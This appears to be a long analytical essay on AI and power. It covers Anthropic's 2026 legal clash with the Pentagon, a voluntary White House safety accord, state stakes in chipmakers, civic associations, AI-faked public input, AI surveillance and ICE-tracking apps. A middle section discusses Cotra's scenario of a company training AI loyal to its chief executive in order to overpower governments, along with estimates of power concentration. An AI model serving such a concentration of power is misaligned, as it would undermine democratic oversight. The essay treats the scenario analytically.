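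Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, Hegseth might contradict that label by using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

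Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater".

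Congress passed the law behind the label in 2010 to stop adversaries from sabotaging military computer systems. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the label, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the label under the second law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

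On 27 August Lin ruled that the measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found that the government should have given the company a chance to respond first, and that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a back door into models it had already delivered, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, which Michael's memo partly blamed on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

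A week later Michael announced that the label still applied (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). The appeals court had left the designation under the second law in place, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, dissented.

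The appeals court also found no breach of the Constitution, so the two courts disagree about the Constitution as well as the wording of two laws. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill under discussion in Congress in July would forbid the Pentagon to apply this label to American companies for declining contract terms.

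### The price of saying no

Any customer may replace a supplier that won't accept its terms, and governments are no exception. Lin's ruling depended on the difference between replacing Anthropic and punishing it. A simple calculation shows why that difference matters. Let G be the revenue a firm earns from the government and R its revenue from everyone else. Let ρ be the share of R that it would lose if the government retaliated, and c what it would lose by complying, for example because staff resign or customers leave. A firm that cares only about money refuses when:

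c > G + ρR

If the government can only cancel its own orders, ρ is zero and refusing costs G. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The measures therefore probably raised the cost of refusing more than tenfold.

The ban could affect so much of Anthropic's business because many large American companies sell to the military. Amazon and Google, which invested in Anthropic and rent it computing power, are both Pentagon contractors. Hegseth's order, read literally, would have forbidden them to deal with Anthropic. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of staying. Lin's ruling brought ρ back towards zero, but the appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon take away G and the business Anthropic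 gets from defence contractors on military projects.

Competition among AI developers protects ordinary customers from any one seller, and it also protected the Pentagon from Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI's deal proved Hegseth right that the Pentagon had other suppliers. If every leading developer had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had to build its own model, compel a company to help or accept the limits. But competitors that agree on what they will not sell may break competition law.

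People outside the two organisations also resisted. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges, retired military officers and a group of Catholic theologians. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. This support helped show that the measures discouraged others from speaking, which Anthropic had to prove. Anthropic still waited four weeks for a court order, and a smaller company might not have survived that long without its customers.

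The government's argument is stronger than Hegseth's language suggests. Voters choose the people who command the army, but not Amodei. North, Wallis and Weingast count political control of the military among the conditions that let a society open up, and a company that could stop an operation halfway through would threaten that control. Michael said Anthropic had once proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its two limits. But Anthropic had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have left military decisions with the government. The worry about black boxes is harder to dismiss, since nobody can fully inspect a model for hidden behaviour. It applies to every supplier, though, so it is a better reason to test all their models than to ban one company's.

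Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning shot. Both sides would probably agree, but Hegseth would say the danger came from the company.

### A voluntary accord

Four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic signed a safety accord with the White House, alongside Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The signatories promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

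The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reported that each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, both to monitor the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. Missing a deadline carries no penalty, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

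Outside auditors could make a difference if they find problems and can publish them. But the AI companies will choose and presumably pay them, an arrangement that has worked badly in accounting. In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

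A voluntary accord also gives an administration more discretion than a law would. A court can order a company to obey a statute, and can stop officials from enforcing it unfairly. Under the accord, officials can overlook a missed deadline by a company they like and penalize one they dislike through contracts and security labels unrelated to audits. Each signatory had seen what happened to Anthropic in February. That may well make them more likely to meet deadlines, but it also gives them a reason to please the White House on matters unrelated to safety.

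The accord's defenders can point out that it produced deadlines in about two months, while Congress has yet to pass a comparable law. It may also be easier to make existing audits legally required than to design a system from scratch.

### When the government owns shares

Ownership ties a government's finances to a company's success. On 7 August 2025 Trump called on Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, to resign because of his business links with China. Two weeks later the US government agreed to take almost 10% of Intel, and Trump was praising Tan. The government paid for the shares with $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded or promised. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

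The US government owns shares in Intel, and even a shareholder that never votes has an interest in the share price. The government also sets tariffs on foreign chips, decides which chips companies may export and buys chips for its own computers, all of which affects Intel and its competitors. A rival that loses a government contract to Intel can no longer be sure that the better product won.

Export licences can also give a government a financial interest in a firm's sales, even if it owns no shares in the firm. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to sell them. The export controls were meant to protect national security. Once the government earns money from each licence, officials have a reason to grant licences that is unrelated to security.

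The size of a stake is a poor guide to the control that comes with it. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed investor bought only 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary but gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares but does not direct the companies. The central bank manages the fund under rules that the government publishes and parliament debates. A government's stake in an AI company is therefore better judged by who votes the shares, who can sell them and whether the same officials also regulate the company.

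### Could a company outgrow its government?

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers a future in which a company no longer has to fear its government. Cotra observes that people increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, for example to find security flaws before attackers do. The leading developers are now within a few months of one another, but if AI takes over AI research and speeds it up enormously, a lead of a few months could become a vast gap in ability. The police and the army would then rely on one company's AI to protect them from that same company's AI.

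Cotra sees two ways the company could use this position. It could train its AI to be loyal to the company's chief executive and then sell it to the government. Or it could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

The events of 2026 give reasons both to doubt this scenario and to take it seriously. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world output, and the government nearly crippled one of the leading AI developers with two social media posts and a letter. The police can reach an AI company's data centres, staff and bank accounts. But seven weeks after the ban, the White House was discussing "opportunities for collaboration" with Anthropic, because the company had built Mythos, a powerful new model with uses in cybersecurity. By then, the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. If only one company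 had such a model and no rival was close, the government would lose much more by carrying out its threats.

Cotra is more interested in two rules for AI companies than in keeping the companies level with one another, since a tighter race would leave them less time to make their systems safe. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, and they would have to train models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would check compliance. The first rule would stop a company from secretly keeping the best AI for itself, but it could also put dangerous abilities on sale before anyone had prepared for them. The second would have been hard to apply to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which asked for "all lawful uses", because two federal courts then reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon had behaved lawfully.

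One reader of Cotra's essay replied that governments are more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, than to lose to them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, similarly sees heads of government as the main danger. In November 2026 it estimated about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up in control of the future, with most of that risk coming from heads of government.

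These figures are judgements, because there are no similar past events from which to calculate a frequency. They also assume that developers have solved AI alignment. Someone who thinks alignment has a 60% chance of being solved would put the overall probability from this route at about 14%, and would need a separate estimate for worlds in which alignment fails. The comparison between routes is probably more useful than the number. A head of government already commands an army and a police force, while a chief executive would have to acquire or defeat them. But a head of government would also need the cooperation of whoever builds the AI, so a company willing to refuse could matter a great deal.

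### The case for working closely together

Some cooperation between governments and AI companies seems unavoidable. Foreign intelligence agencies have strong reasons to steal the most capable models, and few companies could keep them out without a government's help. Governments need companies too. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos before releasing it to anyone outside the company, and then gave some government partners access to help secure critical software. A strict separation would have left both the company and the government worse informed.

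Another argument for close ties between governments and AI firms is that, if AI becomes as dangerous as many of its developers expect, elected governments have a better claim to control it than shareholders do. The United States chose government control of nuclear technology in 1946, when Congress transferred it from the army to a civilian commission and set up a joint congressional committee to oversee it. Private companies still ran many of the plants under contract. This cooperation did not prevent oversight, though much of the work remained secret from the public.

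Cooperation can also be fast. In 2020 the US government paid several companies to develop and manufacture Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and two were in use by the end of the year. Because the programme backed competing firms and had a definite product to deliver, the government did not need to depend on any one of them. It could also buy vaccines in large quantities without owning the companies or telling them what to say in public.

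AI differs from both examples because the government's critics use it in their work. The government was almost the only buyer of nuclear weapons, and vaccines are not a tool for political criticism. Newspapers, unions and opposition parties use the same AI models as the army, so a government that gained control over the companies that make them would also gain influence over tools its critics rely on.

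## Can associations still give citizens collective strength?

A single citizen can seldom stop what a government or an AI company is doing, but many citizens acting together sometimes can. The corridor theory treats this ability to organise as society's side of its balance with the state. AI could change that ability by changing everyday habits, such as how people spend their evenings and whom they ask for help.

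### Why people join, and why they don't

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, gave the classic account of associations in *Democracy in America*. He argued that a great landowner in an aristocracy can get things done because many people have to obey him, whereas citizens of a democracy are individually weak and achieve very little unless they learn to combine. He thought they learned this by practising on small matters. He feared that if the government did the work of associations, people would lose the habit of combining and need the government even more.

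The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. If a campaign succeeds, everyone affected benefits, including those who stayed at home. Someone who weighs only her own costs and benefits joins if:

p × b + s > c

Here b is what success is worth to her, p is how much her help raises the chance of success, and c is what she loses by taking part. The term s is whatever she gets only by taking part, which Olson called a selective incentive.

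Suppose a new building would cost each of 500 households $2,000. Each volunteer who campaigns against it raises the chance of stopping it by two percentage points, so 50 volunteers would be certain to succeed. Volunteering takes up evenings worth $100 to each person. The households could save $1 million for $5,000 worth of effort, but each resident expects her own work to gain her only 0.02 × $2,000 = $40, so she stays at home. Olson concluded that large groups usually need to compel people to join or offer them an extra benefit for joining. The American Medical Association, for example, gave its members journals and help with malpractice suits.

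People often join associations for company. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam studied social capital, the networks between people and the trust and habits of returning favours that grow out of them. Between 1980 and 1993 the number of Americans who bowled rose by 10%, but the number bowling in leagues fell by 40%. Putnam attributed roughly a quarter of the wider decline in civic life to television and other electronic entertainment, and about half to the replacement of older generations by younger ones who joined less.

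The sociologist Theda Skocpol was more interested in how associations are run. Her American Prospect article *Associations Without Members* describes the large American associations of the 1950s, which held local meetings, elected delegates to state and national ones, and usually enrolled professionals alongside farmers and factory workers. In 1955 the General Federation of Women's Clubs had more than 826,000 members in 15,168 local clubs. *A Nation of Organizers* (Skocpol, Ganz and Munson, 2000) showed that such federations mirrored the structure of American government, so a small-town club had a route to the state capital and to Washington.

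From the 1960s, people with a cause more often opened a national office, hired experts and raised money from foundations or by post. The number of national associations rose from about 6,500 in 1958 to almost 23,000 in 1990, while the old federations shrank. Managers could find postal members convenient because such members "contribute without 'meddling'", in the words of two researchers Skocpol quotes. An organisation run this way can still sue a company or lobby a senator, but it will struggle to get many people to a meeting.

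Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner dispute the trend. They found no evidence that groups without members had grown as a proportion of advocacy organisations since the 1960s. Among peace, women's and human rights organisations, membership groups had provided a base for professional ones rather than being replaced by them. This is good evidence about advocacy, but it has little bearing on the lodges and women's clubs whose loss Skocpol most regrets, which did many things besides advocacy.

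### When clubs helped a dictator

Tocqueville and Putnam thought that an active civic life protects democracy. Yet Germany had many clubs in the 1920s and became a dictatorship in 1933. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, tested whether the clubs had helped the Nazis.

Satyanath and colleagues counted 22,127 associations in the surviving directories of 229 towns and cities, and compared the number per 1,000 inhabitants with the rate of entry into the Nazi Party, measured from a random sample of membership cards. Between 1925 and January 1933, towns with more clubs per head than the median had 27% more new party members per head than the others. After the researchers allowed for each town's size and its shares of Catholics and blue-collar workers, a town one standard deviation above average in club density, a fairly ordinary difference, still had at least 15%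 faster entry. Choirs, chess clubs and animal breeders' societies predicted entry about as well as military associations did, so the link does not simply reflect militarists joining clubs.

Towns with many clubs might have differed in some other way that favoured the Nazis, so Satyanath and colleagues traced the clubs back to the revolution of 1848, when citizens demanded freedom of assembly and officials lifted restrictions unevenly. Where democratic associations had taken part in the revolution, clubs were still denser in the 1920s, and those democrats were unlikely to have shared Nazi views. The density of clubs in the 1860s also predicted entry into the Nazi Party. When only towns in the same German state are compared, the estimate falls by about half and is only marginally significant.

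The clubs gave recruiters an audience that already trusted them. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had belonged to two gymnastics clubs for 25 years when he joined the Nazi Party in 1929, and he recruited many new members in those clubs. Relative to the party's vote share, the clubs mattered most while the party was small. In towns with one standard deviation more clubs, the Nazi vote share was 0.9 percentage points higher in 1928, when the party averaged 3.4% in the towns studied, and 1.4 points higher in 1933, when it averaged 40%.

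In German states with more stable governments, a dense network of clubs did not speed up entry into the Nazi Party. In Prussia, one of these states, a coalition of democratic parties governed from 1919 to 1932, cracked down on paramilitaries and for long periods stopped Hitler from speaking. So clubs spread whatever ideas their members bring, and the surrounding government and parties affect whether those ideas become dangerous.

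Most of these clubs also avoided politics, and a choir had little to withhold from a party it disliked. Trade unions could call strikes, but the Nazis abolished them about three months after Hitler took office. An association can check power if its members can jointly refuse something that matters and if it can survive the reaction, and the number of clubs measures neither condition.

### What AI does to the decision to join

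AI could change every term that Olson's volunteer weighs in her decision. The table shows variations on the building example, with all amounts in dollars.

| Her situation | p × b | s | c | Does she join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paperwork by hand, no company | 40 | 0 | 100 | no |
| Enjoys her neighbours' company | 40 | 70 | 100 | yes |
| Enjoys it less, because she has a chatbot to talk to at home | 40 | 20 | 100 | no |
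| AI does most of the paperwork, no company | 40 | 0 | 30 | yes |
| The same, but officials doubt that supporters are real | 20 | 0 | 30 | no |

Chatbots seem able to provide some of the company people find in associations. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos. In a longer trial in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot most each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Neither study measured whether anyone joined or left an association, and a companion that eases someone's loneliness could still lead her to leave a choir.

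The evidence on mutual help is stronger. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions for free. They compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the comparison sites. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a decline on Stack Overflow but none in Reddit's programming communities, and they attributed the difference to stronger social ties on Reddit. The people who left Stack Overflow were apparently those who came only for answers.

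The loss of volunteer communities matters for power because people who help one another can also organize to withhold their work. In 2023, many of Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators stopped work for about two months because the company had restricted their freedom to remove AI-written answers, and they won a revised policy. If the volunteers drift away, no group remains to negotiate with the company.

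### Who is real?

Organised citizens influence officials partly by showing how many people care, and this was already easy to fake before modern AI. When the US telecommunications regulator asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them, and a college student on the other side of the debate generated over 7.7 million. Many of the fake comments were identical or nearly so, which made them easier to spot.

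AI can make every message different. In a 2020 experiment described in *How AI Threatens Democracy* (2023), Kreps and Kriner sent some 7,200 state legislators about 35,000 emails, some written by people and others by GPT-3, an early language model. Response rates were statistically indistinguishable on three of the six issues, and about two percentage points lower for the AI emails on the others. Much better models now exist. In 2025 the moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there. Some of the invented authors claimed to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor.

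Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system with hidden funders detects public anxiety about immigration and drafts a citizens' initiative for mass deportation. The system runs the signature campaign in days and fills online forums with invented supporters, and the measure passes with 58% of the vote. Altman, a political scientist who has long studied direct democracy, regards citizens' initiatives as a safety valve for public anger and fears that AI will make them a source of instability. He proposes watermarks on AI-generated content, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits.

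In this scenario, real voters still have to sign the petition and then vote for it. The speed is the more plausible part. Collecting signatures by hand takes months, during which supporters argue among themselves and opponents organise. A campaign that skips those months could win a vote without leaving behind any group able to defend the result or admit it was a mistake.

Fake supporters also harm real ones, because an official who suspects that half her letters are fake will discount them all. Organisers can respond by relying on people they have met. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) quotes a campaigner against data centres as saying that "no one is in the [Signal] group who we don't personally know." This keeps impostors out but also makes it harder for newcomers to join.

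### Does AI make organising cheaper?

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI saves a union or a residents' group. The nearest figures come from election campaigns. Tech for Campaigns, which supplies volunteers and technology to Democratic candidates, reported that in its 2023 tests, fundraising emails drafted with AI raised at least three times as much per hour of staff work. The group promotes such tools, so it had an interest in the result. More efficient fundraising also mostly helps the kind of organisation Skocpol worried about, which needs its supporters' money more than their participation.

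Local groups face different burdens. One of the 25 participants Totoni and colleagues interviewed had called 55 to 70 lawyers to find one who would help. Others had to request public records, draft petitions and keep track of the documents. An AI agent could do much of this work, though lawyers may be no more willing to respond to it. The inventory of the interviewees' tools includes Signal, Facebook groups, shared Google documents and printed yard signs but no AI model, so AI probably contributed little to whatever these groups achieved.

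### The votes on data centres

They achieved a lot. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Some measures were outright bans, some limited a centre's size, and some only advised the local council.

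Opponents mostly propose such measures where they expect to win, so 40 victories in 41 votes exaggerate their national strength. Public opinion was also already on their side. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. When opinion is that lopsided, the hard part is getting a vote held, and here the organisers made the difference. Mahoney (2026) found in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens, not elected officials, had started more than half of the measures.

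A small group could be enough. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, neighbours collected about 1,000 signatures and won 66% of the vote in April on a measure about tax-funded development that Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) called the first of its kind. Groups also learned from one another. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) reports that Conserve Ohio, a movement with supporters from both parties, helped ten cities and villages restrict large data centres in their charters. All ten votes succeeded, several with over 70%.

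In Olson's terms, the campaigners had nearly every advantage. A few thousand people would bear the burden, and they could foresee its effects on electricity bills, noise and demand for water. They lived near one another, and Totoni and colleagues found that successful groups usually built trust in person before using Signal and Facebook to reach more people. Most importantly, a developer often needs a local body to rezone the land, and that body answers to the voters.

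The votes are a weaker test of whether citizens can beat a determined, well-funded opponent. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors, began with $140 million, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*, and Ruddock thinks it had little to show for its spending. But the fund supports candidates for office. In June, Monterey Park in California passed the first ban by ballot initiative, with about 86% in favour. Governing reported that the measure had no formal opposition and that the developer had already withdrawn.

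Developers can also go elsewhere, and state governments can override many local rules. CoStar reported in June that some developers were already changing their investment plans. To do more than move data centres from one place to another, the campaigners need influence over state and federal governments, as the old federations had. They have made a start. Local groups in the Midwest get advice from statewide coalitions, and in Georgia, where the effect of data centres on electricity bills had become an issue, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates utilities for the first time since 1996.

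### Services without a building

When an Ohio town refuses a data centre, people can still use the AI that would have run there. A company in another state needs no permit to sell the town's employers a system that rejects job applicants. Suppose such a system wrongly costs each of 200,000 applicants $500, and 1,000 volunteers could stop it. The total loss is $100 million, a hundred times what the data centre would have cost its neighbours. But each volunteer adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success, which is worth 50 cents to her, compared with $40 in the data centre example. She also doesn't know who the other applicants are, and may not know that software rejected her.

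Courts can sometimes bring such people together without an association. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, alleging that its tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let his age claim proceed on behalf of applicants across the United States aged 40 and over. These applicants have no meetings at which to decide what they want, and their leverage, like that of the authors who sued Anthropic, depends on a statute and a judge's willingness to treat them as a group.

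Voters can influence how some AI is used locally, because many of the hospitals, school districts and police forces that buy it answer to elected boards or councils. In 2019, after a campaign by civil liberties groups, San Francisco's elected supervisors banned the police and other city departments from using facial recognition. The ban did not cover shops or federal agencies.

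## Can citizens watch a state that is equipped with AI?

San Francisco's supervisors could ban facial recognition because they knew what their police might buy. People elsewhere often learn about a surveillance tool only after officials have used it for months. Voters, judges and reporters cannot object to a tool they have never heard of, so most other checks on government depend on someone watching what the government does. AI makes it easier for the state and its citizens to watch each other, but the state starts with more data and more power to act on what it finds.

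### Reading everything

Governments used to collect far more information than they could review, because somebody had to listen to each tapped call. This was true even of East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, which in 1989 had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 people in the country.

Language models remove most of the limit that human labor places on surveillance. Suppose a police force intercepts a million short messages a day. A person who spends ten seconds on each can read 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so the force needs almost 350 readers. If a model uses 100 tokens per message, it can read them all for $23 at the average 2025 price of open models, or $186 with closed ones.

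*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) explains how surveillance could hurt people whom the state has no wish to arrest. A dictator who cannot tell which citizens would join an uprising has to keep most of them reasonably content, for example with public services that everyone can use. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 people, 20 would lead a revolt. A clinic that costs 10 per resident costs the dictator 10,000. If surveillance identifies the 20, he can arrest them for 100 each, or 2,000 in total, and close the clinic to the other 980 residents because he no longer suspects them.

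Xu tested the theory on Chinese counties, which acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. After acquiring them, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu concluded that better information for the government makes citizens of dictatorships worse off. The evidence is empirical, but it comes from one country and from systems older than today's AI. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that counties with early systems would otherwise have developed like the others.

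*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, questions whether such control can be precise. If protest organisers write 100 of a million messages, a loose setting might catch 90 of them but also flag 1% of the rest, about 10,000 innocent messages. A strict setting might flag only 100 innocent messages but miss half of the organisers'. The essay describes Chinese officials swinging between tight and loose settings, and urges opponents to challenge the "panopticon bluff", the impression that the state sees everything. Better models will make fewer errors, though, and the Chinese counties changed their policies with much cruder tools.

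### Police and immigration agencies in democracies

Elected governments need votes, so they cannot replace services with arrests as easily as Xu's dictator can, but they use similar tools. In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol monitors drivers across the country with licence-plate readers. An algorithm flags cars whose routes look suspicious, and local police may then stop the driver for a minor offence. The report relied on documents, court cases and interviews, which show that the programme exists but not how often it is wrong.

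Immigration agents also carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people from a photograph of their face. Illinois and Chicago sued over the app in January 2026 and alleged that it had been used more than 100,000 times.

London's Metropolitan Police publishes more about its facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. In the year to September 2025, its cameras scanned more than three million faces and officers made 962 arrests. The force counted ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people. These figures come from the police themselves and measure accuracy and arrests, not whether anyone stayed away from a demonstration because of the cameras.

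In an older study, the best-known measurement of that kind of fear in a democracy, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported that views of Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism fell by almost 30% after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how much data the US National Security Agency collected. News coverage may explain some of the change, but it would more likely have drawn readers to those articles than driven them away.

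### Watching from below

The Canadian engineer Steve Mann coined the word "sousveillance" for watching from below. It replaces the French *sur* ("over") in "surveillance" with *sous* ("under"). Mann wore a camera into shops that filmed their customers, and staff often objected. He wanted their discomfort to show that the shops expected customers to accept the same treatment.

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin argued that laws against surveillance would not stop the powerful from watching citizens, so citizens should insist on being able to watch them back. He imagined two cities with cameras on every lamp post, one where only the police can see the pictures and one where anyone can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters.

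The security expert Bruce Schneier replied in 2008 that equal information does not produce equal power. If a police officer demands to see your identification, seeing his helps you very little, because only he has the power to arrest. Brin's proposal works only if somebody with authority over the officer acts on what citizens see.

Filming by citizens has sometimes helped hold the police to account. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident. A 17-year-old bystander, Darnella Frazier, had filmed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder. Yet when the police in Washington, DC, randomly assigned body cameras among more than 2,000 officers, researchers found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints. The contrast may arise because the police usually keep the footage from body cameras,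 though a single famous case is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

Citizens can also piece together what officials hide. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, the investigative group Bellingcat used photos and videos that people posted online to trace the launcher to a Russian brigade. Official investigators reached the same conclusion in 2018.

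AI extends this work to documents. In 2025 a group of Californian universities and news organisations published a database of about 1.5 million pages on police shootings and misconduct, organised with the help of language models. No newspaper could have paid people to read them all. But the reporters got the files only because a 2018 state law had opened them to the public.

### The apps that tracked immigration agents

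ICEBlock let iPhone users anonymously report where they had seen officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It was described as "Waze but for ICE sightings", after the driving app. It appeared in April 2025 and had hundreds of thousands of downloads, according to WBHM's *Legal experts condemn Apple bowing to White House's request*.

In September 2025 a gunman attacked an ICE office in Dallas, and officials said he had looked up apps that track ICE agents. On 2 October the attorney general, Pam Bondi, asked Apple to remove one such app, ICEBlock, and Apple did so the same day, citing information from law enforcement about safety risks. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Apple and Google remove ICE tracking and oversight apps after pressure*, Google removed a similar app but said that the Justice Department had not approached it first.

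The safety argument has some force, since an app that locates armed officers in real time could help someone ambush them. Tsai (2025) pointed out in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store* that Apple had also refused apps that located drink-driving checkpoints. But people can find an ICE office without an app. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Expands Investigation into Apple and Google* (2026) also notes that Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze all mark police on their maps, and that Apple and Google acted without a formal legal request.

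The government also put pressure on tools that documented agents' actions. Mark Hodges's app, Eyes Up, stored videos of ICE operations, and Kae Rosado ran a Facebook group for ICE sightings around Chicago. Apple removed the app and Facebook disabled the group. Hodges's company and Rosado sued in February 2026.

Judge Jorge Alonso ruled for the plaintiffs in April, finding that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by demanding the removals and hinting that the companies might face prosecution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. In May, his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois) forbade any action, "formal or informal", to pressure Facebook into suppressing the group. In August he refused to dismiss the case. On 12 November the government agreed to make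 the ban permanent, according to *VICTORY*, an announcement by FIRE, the free-speech organisation representing the plaintiffs. AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026) also reported the settlement.

The order binds officials but not the companies. In *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) explained that a judge cannot make Apple or Facebook restore anything, because what they carry is their own editorial choice. He concluded in April that the government had already won by sidelining both tools for months.

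Joshua Aaron, who created ICEBlock, has a separate case in Washington. The government argues that he cannot prove its criticism caused Apple's decision to remove the app. A similar argument defeated an earlier suit over the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies, in which the Supreme Court found that the plaintiffs lacked standing. Aaron answers that Bondi publicly took credit for the removal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed no ruling in *Aaron v. Bondi* as of mid-November 2026.

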